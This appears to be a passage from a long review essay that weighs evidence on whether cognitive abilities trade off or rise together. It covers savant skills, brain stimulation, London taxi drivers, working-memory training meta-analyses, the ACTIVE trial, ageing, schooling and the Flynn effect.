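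If Snyder is right, suppressing the parts of the brain that handle concepts should give ordinary people some savant-like skills. He and others tested this with repeated magnetic pulses, which temporarily reduce activity in the area beneath them. The researchers targeted the left anterior temporal lobe, a region important for the meanings of words and objects.

In one experiment, 11 people drew a dog, a horse or a face from memory before, during and after 15 minutes of pulses. Four people's drawings changed markedly in style, though not necessarily for the better. Two of these four also had a session of sham stimulation, during which their style did not change. The same two became better at noticing a duplicated word in a familiar proverb, but the other nine showed no clear improvement at this.

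The most striking result came from an experiment in which 12 people saw between 50 and 150 items on a screen for a second and a half, too briefly to count them, and guessed how many there were. Ten people guessed more accurately just after the pulses, and eight of those ten were worse again an hour later. None of the eight showed this pattern in the sham session, and Snyder puts the probability of so many people showing it by chance at about one in a thousand. The Psychologist reports that one participant went from 3 to 10 good guesses out of 20. It also reports that in the sham session the equipment made the same noises but delivered only weak pulses, over a different part of the head. People may have felt the difference, and might have tried harder when they thought the pulses were real.

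In another experiment, 14 people had 36% fewer false memories after stimulation, and their true memories were unaffected.

Snyder cites one other report of better drawing after stimulation, but he calls the evidence preliminary and says that independent researchers need to replicate it. Without those replications, experiments on 11 to 14 people, only some of whom showed effects, cannot establish his theory. *Neural correlates of free recall of "famous events" in a "hypermnestic" individual*, a brain-imaging study of one person with an exceptional memory, found evidence against a similar idea. The researchers expected activity mainly towards the back of the brain or deep inside it, but found it mainly at the front.

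The theory at least predicts a specific impairment. Snyder notes that suppressing the left anterior temporal lobe can temporarily make people worse at understanding words and pictures. If the same pulses made the same people better at guessing numbers and worse at understanding words, this would be good evidence for a narrow version of the opposition claim, in which awareness of detail competes with awareness of meaning.

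### Skills that appear after brain damage

Some people acquire a savant skill after an injury or illness. Treffert describes a nine-year-old boy, Mr. Z, who became mute, deaf and partly paralysed after a bullet wound to the left side of his brain, and then showed savant mechanical skills. An eight-year-old began to calculate calendar dates after surgeons removed the left half of his brain. Miller reported on 12 people who developed exceptional artistic or musical skills along with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that gradually destroys the front and sides of the brain.

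Artistic creativity that emerges during frontotemporal dementia is better evidence of a tradeoff than savant skills in general, because the gain and the loss happen in the same person, one after the other. *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, a study of 119 patients, found that this creativity tended to appear early in the disease and disproportionately in patients whose temporal lobes were most affected. A plausible mechanism is that the disease may damage regions that normally hold back part of the visual cortex. This resembles Snyder's theory, and the evidence comes from different researchers and a much larger sample.

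But the reports may exaggerate the gain. *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind* points out that they rest on subjective judgements of whatever the patients happened to produce, rather than objective tests. Doctors are also much more likely to write about a patient who starts painting than about the many who do not. A patient may also improve simply by painting a lot, and someone who has lost other ways of expressing himself has a new reason to practise. Didic et al., in *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia*, describe a man for whom art became a way of communicating.

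Even if the release of the visual cortex is real, we can learn little from it about how healthy people differ. These patients lost language, judgement or movement to a disease or an injury, and a few of them gained a skill. This does not mean that healthy people with a particular talent are generally weaker in other abilities.

### Did humans give up memory for language?

The primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2021) suggests in *Primate Memory* that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have had an extraordinary memory for things seen at a glance, and that humans lost this ability and gained language in return.

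His main evidence is a young chimpanzee, Ayumu. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa showed Ayumu five numerals scattered over a touch screen, then covered them with white squares. He had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers underneath. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short to move the eyes around the screen, he was right about 79% of the time. Someone touching squares at random would succeed once in 120 attempts. Nine university students did worse than Ayumu, and their accuracy fell as the time got shorter, whereas his barely changed.

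The comparison was unfair to the students because each did a single session of 50 trials, while Ayumu did ten such sessions after years of practice with numerals. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. *The Chimp Challenge*, an online version of the experiment, also showed that humans can do better than the students.

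Matsuzawa replies that no human, however well practised, has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. That task differs from the five-numeral one because the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first. Both sides could therefore be right, since Ayumu may be faster than any human with nine numerals while trained people can match his accuracy with five.

Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, go further and estimate that chimpanzees can hold only two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with about seven in humans. Part of their evidence is that a quarter of the chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea never learn to crack nuts, which requires combining a nut with a stone anvil and a stone hammer. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Ayumu's performance. A player who remembered only the first three positions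 would have to guess the order of the last two and be right half the time. To reach 79%, Ayumu must have remembered at least four positions in more than half of the trials. He may be unusual, though, since his mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

None of this supports the claim that humans gave up memory to gain language. Even a clear chimpanzee advantage in memory would show only that each species is better at something, as squirrels are at finding acorns. It would not show that one ability had to shrink for the other to grow, and nobody can test the memory of the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

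### London taxi drivers

The strongest evidence that a narrow skill can weaken other abilities comes from people who learned their skill as adults. London taxi drivers must memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest to get a licence, which usually takes three to four years. *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (Woollett and Maguire, 2009) compared 20 licensed drivers with 20 other men of similar age, education and IQ on 22 measures of memory. The groups differed significantly on eight. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, calculated from the group averages. A plus sign means the drivers did better.

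| Measure | Drivers compared with other men |
|---|---|
| Judging which London landmarks are closer together | +1.1 |
| Remembering facts about their own past | +0.9 |
| Recognising London landmarks | +0.7 |
| Recalling word pairs after a delay | −0.7 |
| Learning word pairs | −0.8 |
| Redrawing a complex figure after a delay | −1.0 |
| Recalling where objects were after a delay | −1.0 |
| Learning where 16 objects were on a board | −1.4 |

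The losses are about as large as the gains. A difference of one standard deviation puts the average driver below about five in six of the other men. All five losses involve linking one new thing to another, such as an object to a place. The drivers had no significant trouble remembering single faces, words or buildings. Their general ability was also intact, with an average verbal IQ of 98, against 99 for the other men, and almost identical scores for abstract reasoning. They repeated digits slightly better than the other men, but that difference could easily be chance.

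Woollett and Maguire suggest that the drivers' mental map of London may take up capacity in the hippocampus that new associations would otherwise use. The drivers had more tissue at the back of the hippocampus than the other men and less at the front. But two findings fit this explanation imperfectly. The drivers' scores on the tests they did badly on were not related to the size of either part, and men who had driven for longer did not do significantly worse.

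These estimates are probably too high. With 20 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the significant differences tend to be ones that chance has exaggerated. The drivers also scored slightly lower on 13 of the 14 memory measures that showed no significant difference. These measures overlap, so 13 out of 14 is less remarkable than it looks, but it could mean that the drivers had slightly worse memories in general, perhaps from before they trained. They were also three years older on average.

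But the earlier comparison with bus drivers also found that taxi drivers were worse at redrawing the complex figure. *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* links changes in the brain to the training itself, which makes it more likely that the training also caused the memory losses. Together, these findings are reasonable evidence for a limited form of the opposition claim, that learning an enormous amount of one kind of material can make it noticeably harder to learn some related kinds. They are not evidence that the skill lowers general ability, which the study found almost unchanged.

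The drivers' training may also help or hinder them depending on what they are trying to learn. *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments* (Woollett and Maguire, 2010) reports that taxi drivers learned their way around an unfamiliar town better than other people did, but had more difficulty with a new district that they had to fit into their existing map of London.

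## Does training one ability raise the others?

Training one ability usually does little to improve dissimilar ones, even those that correlate with it across people. A student known as SF is an extreme example. At first he could repeat about seven random digits read out at one per second, which is ordinary. *Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) reports that after more than 250 hours of practice over two years, he could repeat about 80. His span for random consonants was still about seven.

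On the fourth day of practice, SF said he had reached his limit. On the fifth, he began to treat groups of digits as running times, and his span jumped by four standard deviations. He was a good long-distance runner, so he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. When digits could not be a time, he gave them another meaning, such as an age of 89.6 years for 896. The method did not help him with consonants, which he could not turn into running times. *Skilled Memory* describes SF as average for a college student in both memory and intelligence, and the method does not seem to depend on a knowledge of running. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two other people with average spans who trained on strings of 80 to 90 digits by turning them into historical dates or concrete nouns.

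Many intelligence tests include repeating digits, so SF's results also show how badly a correlation between people can mislead us about training. He gained 73 digits, which is more than 36 standard deviations even if the standard deviation were as large as two digits. In the Scottish sample that took the WAIS-R, repeating digits correlated at only 0.14 with assembling puzzles. If practice raised puzzle scores in line with that correlation, SF would have improved at puzzles by five standard deviations, putting him ahead of all but about one person in 3.5 million, which nobody would expect. The correlation comes from people who had not practised, and whatever makes some of them better at repeating digits is not what SF acquired.

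### Training working memory

Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, and far transfer is improvement on tasks unlike it. SF's skill did not transfer even to letters. Working memory looked like a better target for training because it seems to be involved in most kinds of reasoning. Measures of working memory and of fluid intelligence share about half their variance.

The best-known training task is the dual n-back. Squares appear in different places on a screen while a voice reads out letters, and the player must notice when the square's position or the letter matches the one *n* steps earlier. When the player does well, *n* goes up. In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues reported that this practice raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence, and that more practice raised them further. According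 to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, the study's four training groups practised for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, about 25 minutes a day, and the control groups did no training.

In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) put the reported effect at 0.68 of a standard deviation, or about 10 IQ points, which would be remarkable for a few hours of practice. They doubted it because it came from combining four small studies, some with only seven or eight people in a group, and only two of the four found a gain in intelligence. The evidence that more practice produced larger gains is also weak, because the studies differed in other ways. The 8-day groups took a different intelligence test from the rest, and the 19-day groups had twice as long to finish theirs as the 12- and 17-day groups.

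Redick and colleagues then ran their own trial. Twenty-four young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back. Another 29 did 20 sessions of a visual search task, in which they looked for a letter F among Es and Ts and reported which way it faced. A third group of 20 did no training. Everyone took 17 other tests, including eight of fluid intelligence, before, halfway through and after the training period. Both training groups got better at the task they practised, but the three groups' changes in scores did not differ significantly on any of the 17 tests.

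The trainees often thought they had improved anyway. Ten of the 23 people in the n-back group said the study had changed how they went about their daily activities, compared with five of the 49 other participants. One thought it had helped with memorising orders at work.

This trial is good evidence against large gains, but not against small ones. On any single test, the margin of error for comparing the n-back group with the untrained group was about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so a true gain or loss of 0.2 could easily have gone unnoticed.

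### Active and passive control groups

People usually do better the second time they take a test. A passive control group, which takes the tests but doesn't train in between, lets researchers subtract this improvement, but not the effects of expecting to improve or wanting weeks of effort to have been worthwhile. To help account for those effects, researchers can use an active control group, which trains on something that should not help.

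Suppose that retaking a test raises everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, and that people who have spent weeks training try harder, which adds another 0.3. A useless programme will then seem to add 0.3 when researchers compare it with passive controls, and nothing when they compare it with active ones.

In 2013, Melby-Lervåg and Hulme combined 22 comparisons between people who had trained their working memory and people who had not. The average gain in non-verbal ability was 0.38 in the 12 comparisons with passive controls and 0.00 in the 10 with active controls.

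Two years later, a more favourable meta-analysis by Au, Sheehan and colleagues (2015) combined 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults and found a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, or between 3 and 4 IQ points. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*, Melby-Lervåg and Hulme argued that the analysis left out relevant studies, ignored differences between the groups before training, and did not separate active from passive controls carefully enough. Their own calculation roughly halved the gain.

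| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Average gain | With active controls only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, 2013 (all working memory training) | 22 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Au, Sheehan and colleagues, 2015 (n-back) | 24 | 0.24 | – |
| Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, 2015 (n-back) | 39 | 0.13 | 0.09 (not significant) |

Au, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2016), in *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective*, defended the higher figure. Some of their objections are fair. The critics had counted several control groups more than once, and had included a large study that had a negative result but did not use n-back training.

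They argue mainly that if expectations explained the gains, active controls should improve more than passive ones. But the passive controls improved by 0.28 and the active controls by 0.08, a difference that was not significant. The trained groups did differ, improving more in studies with passive controls although they had done the same kind of training. Those studies also tended to take place outside the United States and to pay participants less, so something other than the type of control group could explain the larger gains.

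This objection to blaming everything on passive controls is reasonable, but it does little to show that the training works. Four of the studies had both kinds of control group, which allows a fairer comparison. The difference between the two kinds was −0.02, but the margin of error was about 0.3, so expectations could still account for the whole gain of 0.24. If the same training produces larger gains in some studies for unknown reasons, those reasons might have nothing to do with working memory. The independent writer Gwern also found, in *Dual n-Back Meta-Analysis*, that the gains depended heavily on whether the controls were active or passive.

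Larger analyses have mostly supported the critics. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) covered 145 comparisons from 87 publications in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*. Training reliably improved performance on other working memory tasks, but it did not convincingly improve reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic when the controls were active. Sala, Gobet and colleagues combined earlier meta-analyses in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). They found near transfer from working memory training, but the average far transfer was zero after they adjusted for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

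Some trials have not found even near transfer. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* compared six weeks of online training with both an active and a passive control group. Scores on several tests rose about equally in all three groups, as they would if people were getting used to the tests. Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013) found that people kept their gains on the trained tasks for at least six months without improving on anything else.

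A trial in schools shows most directly why the correlation between abilities is a poor guide to whether training one will raise the others. In *Is Working Memory Training Effective?*, Rode, Robson and colleagues (2014) gave 156 third-grade children about 17 sessions of working memory training, while 126 others had ordinary lessons. Children who did well on the training task also tended to do well on other working memory tests and at school. The trained children became much better at the training task, but their extra gains on the other measures, compared with the untrained children, were very small and inconsistent across measures.

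This can happen because a test score depends on skills specific to that test as well as on *g*. Practice can greatly improve those skills without changing *g*, in which case no other score needs to change.

### Dose, individual differences and outcome measures

Defenders of working memory training say that trials that found no benefit may have used too little of it. To see whether the amount of training mattered, Redick and colleagues tested people after 10 sessions and again after 20, and found no sign of a gain in fluid intelligence at either point. Twenty sessions was slightly more than the longest programme in the 2008 study, which had reported gains. Much longer training might still raise fluid intelligence.

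Another reply is that training helps only some people. In a 2011 study of children, Jaeggi and colleagues found no overall improvement in fluid intelligence. But when they divided the trained children by how much they had improved at the training game, those who had improved most also did better on the intelligence tests. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* reports no significant transfer when other children were divided in the same way.

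Even if other studies had repeated the result, it would not show that the training worked. Children who make rapid progress at a game may be more motivated than the rest or may be developing faster, and either could raise their scores on a second intelligence test. Randomly assigning children to groups protects against such differences, but not when researchers compare only the most successful trainees with the whole control group.

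The choice of tests can make the effects of training look narrower or broader than they are. Three of the fluid intelligence tests in Redick and colleagues' trial had only five or six questions each, and people got most of them right at the start, which left little room to improve. But leaving those three out didn't change the result. In *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects*, training at first seemed to have raised the children's overall IQ. The gain came mostly from subtests that depend on working memory, such as repeating digits and mental arithmetic, and from vocabulary and similarity questions that the children had seen before.

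### Chess and music

Children who play chess or an instrument tend to do better than average on cognitive tests. This could be because the lessons make children cleverer, as advocates of teaching both have often concluded, or equally because able children are more likely to take up either and keep going.

Jerrim and colleagues tested whether chess lessons improve children's maths in a trial in 100 English primary schools. An educational charity published the results in 2016. In half of the schools, children aged nine and ten had about 30 hours of chess lessons in place of other classes. A year later, they did no better in maths than children in the other schools. The result is stronger than most in the area because the trial was large and the researchers measured the children long after any initial enthusiasm had worn off.

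Music lessons raised children's IQ in at least one well-known experiment, but later studies have not generally supported the result. In *Music Lessons Enhance IQ* (2004), Schellenberg offered six-year-olds a year of keyboard, singing or drama lessons, or no lessons. The two music groups gained 7.0 IQ points on average, and the other two gained 4.3. The drama lessons were an active control, so the difference of 2.7 points is harder to dismiss than most. In *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (2020), Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies and found a small average benefit (effect size 0.18), which disappeared in the studies that assigned children at random and used active controls.

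### The ACTIVE trial

The best evidence that training can have wider benefits comes from older people. The ACTIVE trial, which began in 1998, assigned 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over to training in memory, reasoning or speed of processing, or to a passive control group. Training took up to ten sessions of about an hour. People in the speed group identified an object flashed in the centre of a screen while noticing another near the edge, and the flashes became shorter as people improved. Some people in each training group also had booster sessions one and three years later.

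Each kind of training mainly improved the ability it targeted. Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* that 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group improved reliably on tests of the ability they had practised. The benefits of speed and reasoning training were still measurable ten years later, but they did not amount to far transfer. Gross, Rebok and Boot (2019), some of whom worked on the trial, accept in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* that cognitive training usually fails to improve untrained abilities or everyday functioning.

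*Alzheimer's disease prevention* notes that all three trained groups reported less decline in daily activities after ten years. Because people rated themselves and the controls had done no training, expectations could have influenced this result. Dementia is a more objective outcome, and *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports a 29% lower rate of it in the speed-training group after ten years. The confidence interval ran from 50% lower to 0.2% lower, so the result was only just significant.

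Coe and colleagues followed 2,021 of the participants for 20 years through their health insurance claims. Nearly half of the control group received a dementia diagnosis. The table gives each group's rate of diagnosis as a multiple of the control group's, so 0.75 means a rate 25% lower.

| Group | Rate compared with controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Memory training | 0.85 | 0.70–1.02 |
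| Reasoning training | 0.88 | 0.73–1.07 |
| Speed training, everyone | 0.87 | 0.72–1.05 |
| Speed training with boosters | 0.75 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Speed training without boosters | 1.01 | 0.81–1.27 |

The lower rate after speed training with boosters received most of the attention, but there are good reasons to be cautious about it. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) quotes the agency's director as saying that simple brain training may help people stay mentally healthy for years longer. However, none of the three kinds of training had a significant effect overall, and the boosted speed group was one of six subgroups that Coe and colleagues compared with the controls. Only people who had completed at least eight of the first ten sessions could receive boosters, and they may have been healthier than average, while the control group included everyone.

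A fairer comparison uses only people in the speed group who qualified for boosters, some of whom were randomly assigned to receive them. The boosted group's rate was 19% lower than the others', with a confidence interval from 34% lower to no difference. Coe and colleagues say they accidentally left the boosters out of their preregistered plans. One of them owns stock in the company that sells the speed training. The result deserves another trial, but it is weak evidence that a few more hours of practice prevented dementia two decades later.

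*Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* (2025) takes a more favourable view of the research as a whole, and cites studies in which speed training reduced falls and halved at-fault car crashes. Some of these benefits may be real. The speed group practised something close to what drivers do when they notice things at the edge of their vision while looking ahead, so safer driving could be a useful case of fairly near transfer. It would not mean that the training had raised general ability.

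### Did the untrained abilities get worse?

These trials count against the assumption that improving one ability improves all the others. They also count against the opposition claim. If raising one ability lowered others, trained people should have scored lower than the controls on some of the untrained tests, and in general they did not.

There are a few exceptions. For example, people who trained for 19 days in the 2008 n-back study did worse than controls on a timed test of matching symbols to digits. But researchers have given trainees many tests, and about one in 40 should show a significant loss by chance even if training has no effect.

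A small loss spread over many abilities would be much harder to detect. Suppose training raises working memory by 0.8 of a standard deviation, about the gain on verbal tasks in the 2013 meta-analysis, and this is offset by equal losses in nine other abilities. Each would fall by only 0.09. No single trial of working memory training could detect that, but a meta-analysis might. For n-back studies with active controls, Melby-Lervåg and Hulme estimated a gain in fluid intelligence of 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.25. A loss of 0.09 is just outside this range, which is evidence against a complete tradeoff but doesn't rule out a partial one. Studies with active controls would also miss any harm that all intensive practice does to other abilities, because it would affect both groups equally.

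The amount of training matters too. Twenty half-hour sessions come to ten hours, a tiny part of anyone's time and probably of their capacity to learn. London taxi drivers study for three or four years, and their losses were in learning new associations, an ability that puzzles made of abstract figures hardly measure. SF practised for much longer than the n-back trainees, and his memory for consonants did not get worse, but that is one ability in one person. The trials are good evidence that moderate improvement in one ability doesn't noticeably harm reasoning, but much weaker evidence about what happens when someone pushes a single skill to an extreme, or when training lasts for years and covers many subjects at once, as schooling does.

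## Do abilities rise and fall together over a lifetime and across generations?

Most training programmes last a few weeks and target one ability. The effects of ageing, schooling and generational change build up over years and reach many abilities, so they might reveal links that a training trial would miss. Ageing comes closest to moving all abilities together. Schooling raises scores on many tests without clearly raising *g*, and score changes between generations have been very uneven across tests. A person's day-to-day ups and downs on different tasks are only loosely related.

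### Ageing

To find out whether people who decline quickly in one ability also decline quickly in others, researchers must test the same people repeatedly. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019), in *Coupled Cognitive Changes in Adulthood*, combined 22 such datasets, covering more than 30,000 adults over periods of about 3 to 21 years. They used only studies that separated real change from measurement error, because subtracting one noisy score from another gives an even noisier result.

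On average, different abilities shared 60% of the variation in how people changed, close to the 56% they shared in people's levels of ability. Changes in two abilities therefore typically correlate at about 0.60, so about 70 of every 100 people whose memory declines faster than average will also lose mental speed faster than average.

For each ability, the table gives the average change, in standard deviations, and how much of the variation in people's changes was shared with other abilities.

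| Ability | Average change per decade | Variation in change shared with other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed | −0.68 | 69% |
| Spatial ability | −0.58 | 68% |
| Reasoning | −0.57 | 64% |
| Memory for events and lists | −0.46 | 58% |
| Verbal knowledge | −0.19 | 46% |

Over twenty years, the average person would lose about 1.4 standard deviations of processing speed but only 0.4 of verbal knowledge. In younger adults, the averages move in opposite directions. Speed falls steadily from early adulthood while vocabulary grows until people are in their 60s, according to *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence*. Even so, people who lose speed unusually quickly tend to gain less vocabulary than others, or to lose more.

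People who started with high ability declined neither faster nor slower than the rest, so this shared decline does not just reflect existing differences in *g*. The shared portion was 65% in studies that took care to exclude or adjust for dementia, so a minority of people losing every ability at once to dementia does not explain the correlation either. The shared portion also seems to grow with age, from about 45% at 35 to 70% at 85, although few of the studies covered people under 50.

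Individual estimates vary widely, and in one study the correlations between changes in memory, speed and verbal fluency were only 0.16 to 0.33. The shared decline, like *g*, need not have a single cause. Tucker-Drob and colleagues think that thousands of genetic and environmental influences could each affect many abilities.

Tucker-Drob and others later found that people with the largest losses in abilities like memory gained the least knowledge. They used two studies that followed people for up to 18 years, a Swedish one and an American one that had already contributed to the meta-analysis. Psychologists have often supposed that older people make up for failing memory and reasoning with growing knowledge. Ulman Lindenberger, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge* that the finding limits how far knowledge can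 compensate.

As in the car-house paradox, though, differences in resources could hide a tradeoff within each person, here because people lose resources at different rates. Suppose two people each start with 100 units, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. As they age, one keeps 90 units and the other 70, and both now put 60% into knowledge. The first gains 4 points of knowledge and loses 14 of reasoning, while the second loses 8 of knowledge and 22 of reasoning. Both shifted resources from reasoning to knowledge, yet the one who lost less reasoning also did better on knowledge. Coupled ageing is therefore good evidence that something broad drives the decline, but it doesn't rule out competition between abilities.

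### Good days and bad days

A person's abilities might also fluctuate together from one day to the next. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, using the COGITO study, in which 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did the same nine tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. Three tasks measured speed, three measured memory for things like word lists, and three measured working memory. A positive correlation across one person's days means that when she remembers more words than usual, she also tends to compare shapes faster than usual.

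Schmiedek and colleagues compared each person's correlations across days with the correlations across people on tests taken before the daily sessions began. None of the 101 participants' daily patterns matched the pattern across people within the margin of error. The daily patterns also differed from one participant to another.

Practice complicates the comparison. Someone who slowly improves at everything will show positive correlations across days for that reason alone, so the researchers repeated the analysis after removing gradual trends. These are the average loadings of the three broad abilities on a general factor:

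| | Speed | Memory | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across people | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Across days, including practice | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Across days, without gradual trends | −0.06 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

When practice effects were included, the average loadings were at least as high across days as across people. When they were removed, speed was unrelated to the other two abilities. Memory and working memory still looked closely related, but individual tasks loaded so weakly on them that a memory task and a working memory task would correlate at 0.17 at most. For almost every task, predicting someone's score on a given day from the correlations across people worked no better than guessing that person's usual score.

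Measurement error may explain some of this. One person's performance varies less from day to day than performance varies across people, so error has more influence on the within-person correlations. But there is also no reason to expect these to match the correlations between people, because some causes of differences between people, such as genes, don't change within one person from day to day.

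Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes put effort into one task at the expense of another. This would create temporary negative correlations within a person, while months of practice on both tasks could still contribute to a positive correlation across people. They could not check this because they did not measure motivation for each task. Speed's loading of −0.06 is also so close to zero that speed seems independent of the other abilities rather than opposed to them.

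The daily practice also changed what some of the tasks measured. Before the practice, working memory in these tasks correlated with reasoning on a standard intelligence test at 0.82 to 0.96, depending on how fast the items appeared. Afterwards, the correlations were 0.50 to 0.68. This fits the results of targeted training, in which people often improve at a task without improving the ability it originally measured.

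COGITO is one study of young adults, and there is little else to compare it with. Beck, Hawks and Graham (2025) observe in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Coupling* that almost everything psychologists know about the links between cognitive abilities comes from comparisons between people.

### Schooling

People who spend longer in education have higher IQs, partly because able students stay on. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 142 estimates from studies designed to separate the effect of education from the effect of able students staying on. The studies had more than 600,000 participants in total and made three kinds of comparison.

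| Who the studies compared | IQ points per extra year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People with equal early test scores who went on to have more or less education | 1.2 | The early tests measured ability imperfectly |
| People who did or did not have to stay longer because of a change in the law | 2.1 | The result may apply only to people who would otherwise have left early |
| Children on either side of the birthday cutoff for starting school | 5.2 | No study followed the children into adulthood |

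In the 1960s Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but at different times in different places. Brinch and Galloway used these differences in timing to estimate that each extra year of schooling raised young men's scores on a later military test by 3.7 points.

The estimate of 5.2 points cannot hold for every year of school. Twelve years at that rate would add more than 60 points, enough to take someone from a serious intellectual disability to well above average. Some of the gain probably comes from direct teaching of the material on the tests. In the birthday-cutoff studies, scores rose by 6.2 points a year on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 on other tests.

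Another reason the estimate of 1.2 may be too high is that the early test measures ability imperfectly. If two students have the same score at age 12 and only one goes on to university, that one was probably a little more able than the score suggested. With a test reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.4 between early scores and years of education, and a standard deviation of 3 years of education, each extra year would seem to add about half an IQ point even if education had no effect. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a critique of this method, allows for this problem and finds a smaller benefit from higher education.

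The evidence that schooling has some effect on test scores is still strong, because studies of birthday cutoffs and changes in schooling laws don't depend on an early test. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell whether schooling raises *g*, since most of the studies reported only scores on separate tests.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied how education affects cognitive abilities in 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and they took ten varied tests at about 70. If education raises *g*, people with more education should do better on every test, in proportion to the test's loading on *g*. The researchers compared a model in which education worked this way with one in which it affected individual tests directly, and with one that combined both effects.

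The model with only direct effects fitted best. In it, education was linked to better scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on the one that involved remembering a story. The other three tests involved repeating digits backwards, rearranging letters and numbers, and copying a sequence of positions. All three depend heavily on working memory, the ability most closely tied to the general factor in COGITO.

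Schooling therefore seems to improve a wide range of skills, but not all of them. Scores on the other three tests did not fall significantly, so the result does not support the opposition claim.

This is only moderate evidence that schooling leaves *g* unchanged, because all three models fitted the data well. The participants had also left education about half a century earlier, and a general benefit might have faded by then. Ritchie and colleagues had only one test from childhood, so they could not measure the change in *g* directly. The interpretation also depends on what *g* is. Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020), in *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, distinguish between *g* as a cause of test scores and *g* as a product of abilities that help one another to develop. If it is a product, *g* could rise through improvements in many separate skills.

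### The Flynn effect

Publishers of intelligence tests set the average score at 100 for each new edition. When people take both an old edition and a new one, they usually score higher on the old one, because it compares them with an earlier generation that got fewer questions right. This rise in performance across generations is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. *Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* puts it at about three IQ points per decade.

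The gains differ greatly between tests. Flynn calculated that between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions about what two things have in common, but only about 2 points each on arithmetic and general knowledge. Ritchie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that gains tend to be larger on tests with lower loadings on *g*. Important exceptions include puzzles made of abstract figures, which have high loadings but have shown some of the largest gains. Still, a general rise in *g* would not produce such different gains in arithmetic and in finding similarities.

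In some countries scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose until the mid-1970s birth cohorts and then declined. The same pattern appeared among brothers, so the decline cannot simply be due to a change in which families had more children. Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) reported falling reasoning scores among German school students between 2012 and 2022.

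Recent American results are mixed. Dworak, Revelle and Condon (2023) analysed online tests taken by about 394,000 adults between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for verbal reasoning, abstract figure puzzles, and series of letters and numbers, but rose for mentally rotating objects, which the tests included only from 2011. Participants chose to take the free test, so changes in who took it or how hard they tried could explain part of the pattern, although a lack of effort would not easily explain why one score rose while the others fell. The opposite trends could also have separate causes, so they do not show that better mental rotation made people worse at reasoning.

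Averages can move apart like this while abilities stay positively correlated within every generation. If every child gained 24 points on similarities and 2 on arithmetic, each child would be as far from the new averages as from the old ones, so the correlation would not change. Something that affects a whole generation about equally, such as a change in what schools teach, can greatly raise one average without making children differ more from one another.

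Even combining the generations might not reveal the uneven gains. Suppose similarities and arithmetic correlate at 0.45 in both 1947 and 2002, with a standard deviation of 15 points each time. In a sample with equal numbers of children from the two years, the correlation is 0.39, which looks ordinary. If arithmetic had instead fallen by 24 points while similarities rose by 24, the correlation in the combined sample would be −0.12, but it would still be 0.45 within each generation. A positive manifold within a group is therefore compatible with any pattern of differences between groups, including a rise in one ability as large as the fall in another.

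## What causes the positive manifold in people?

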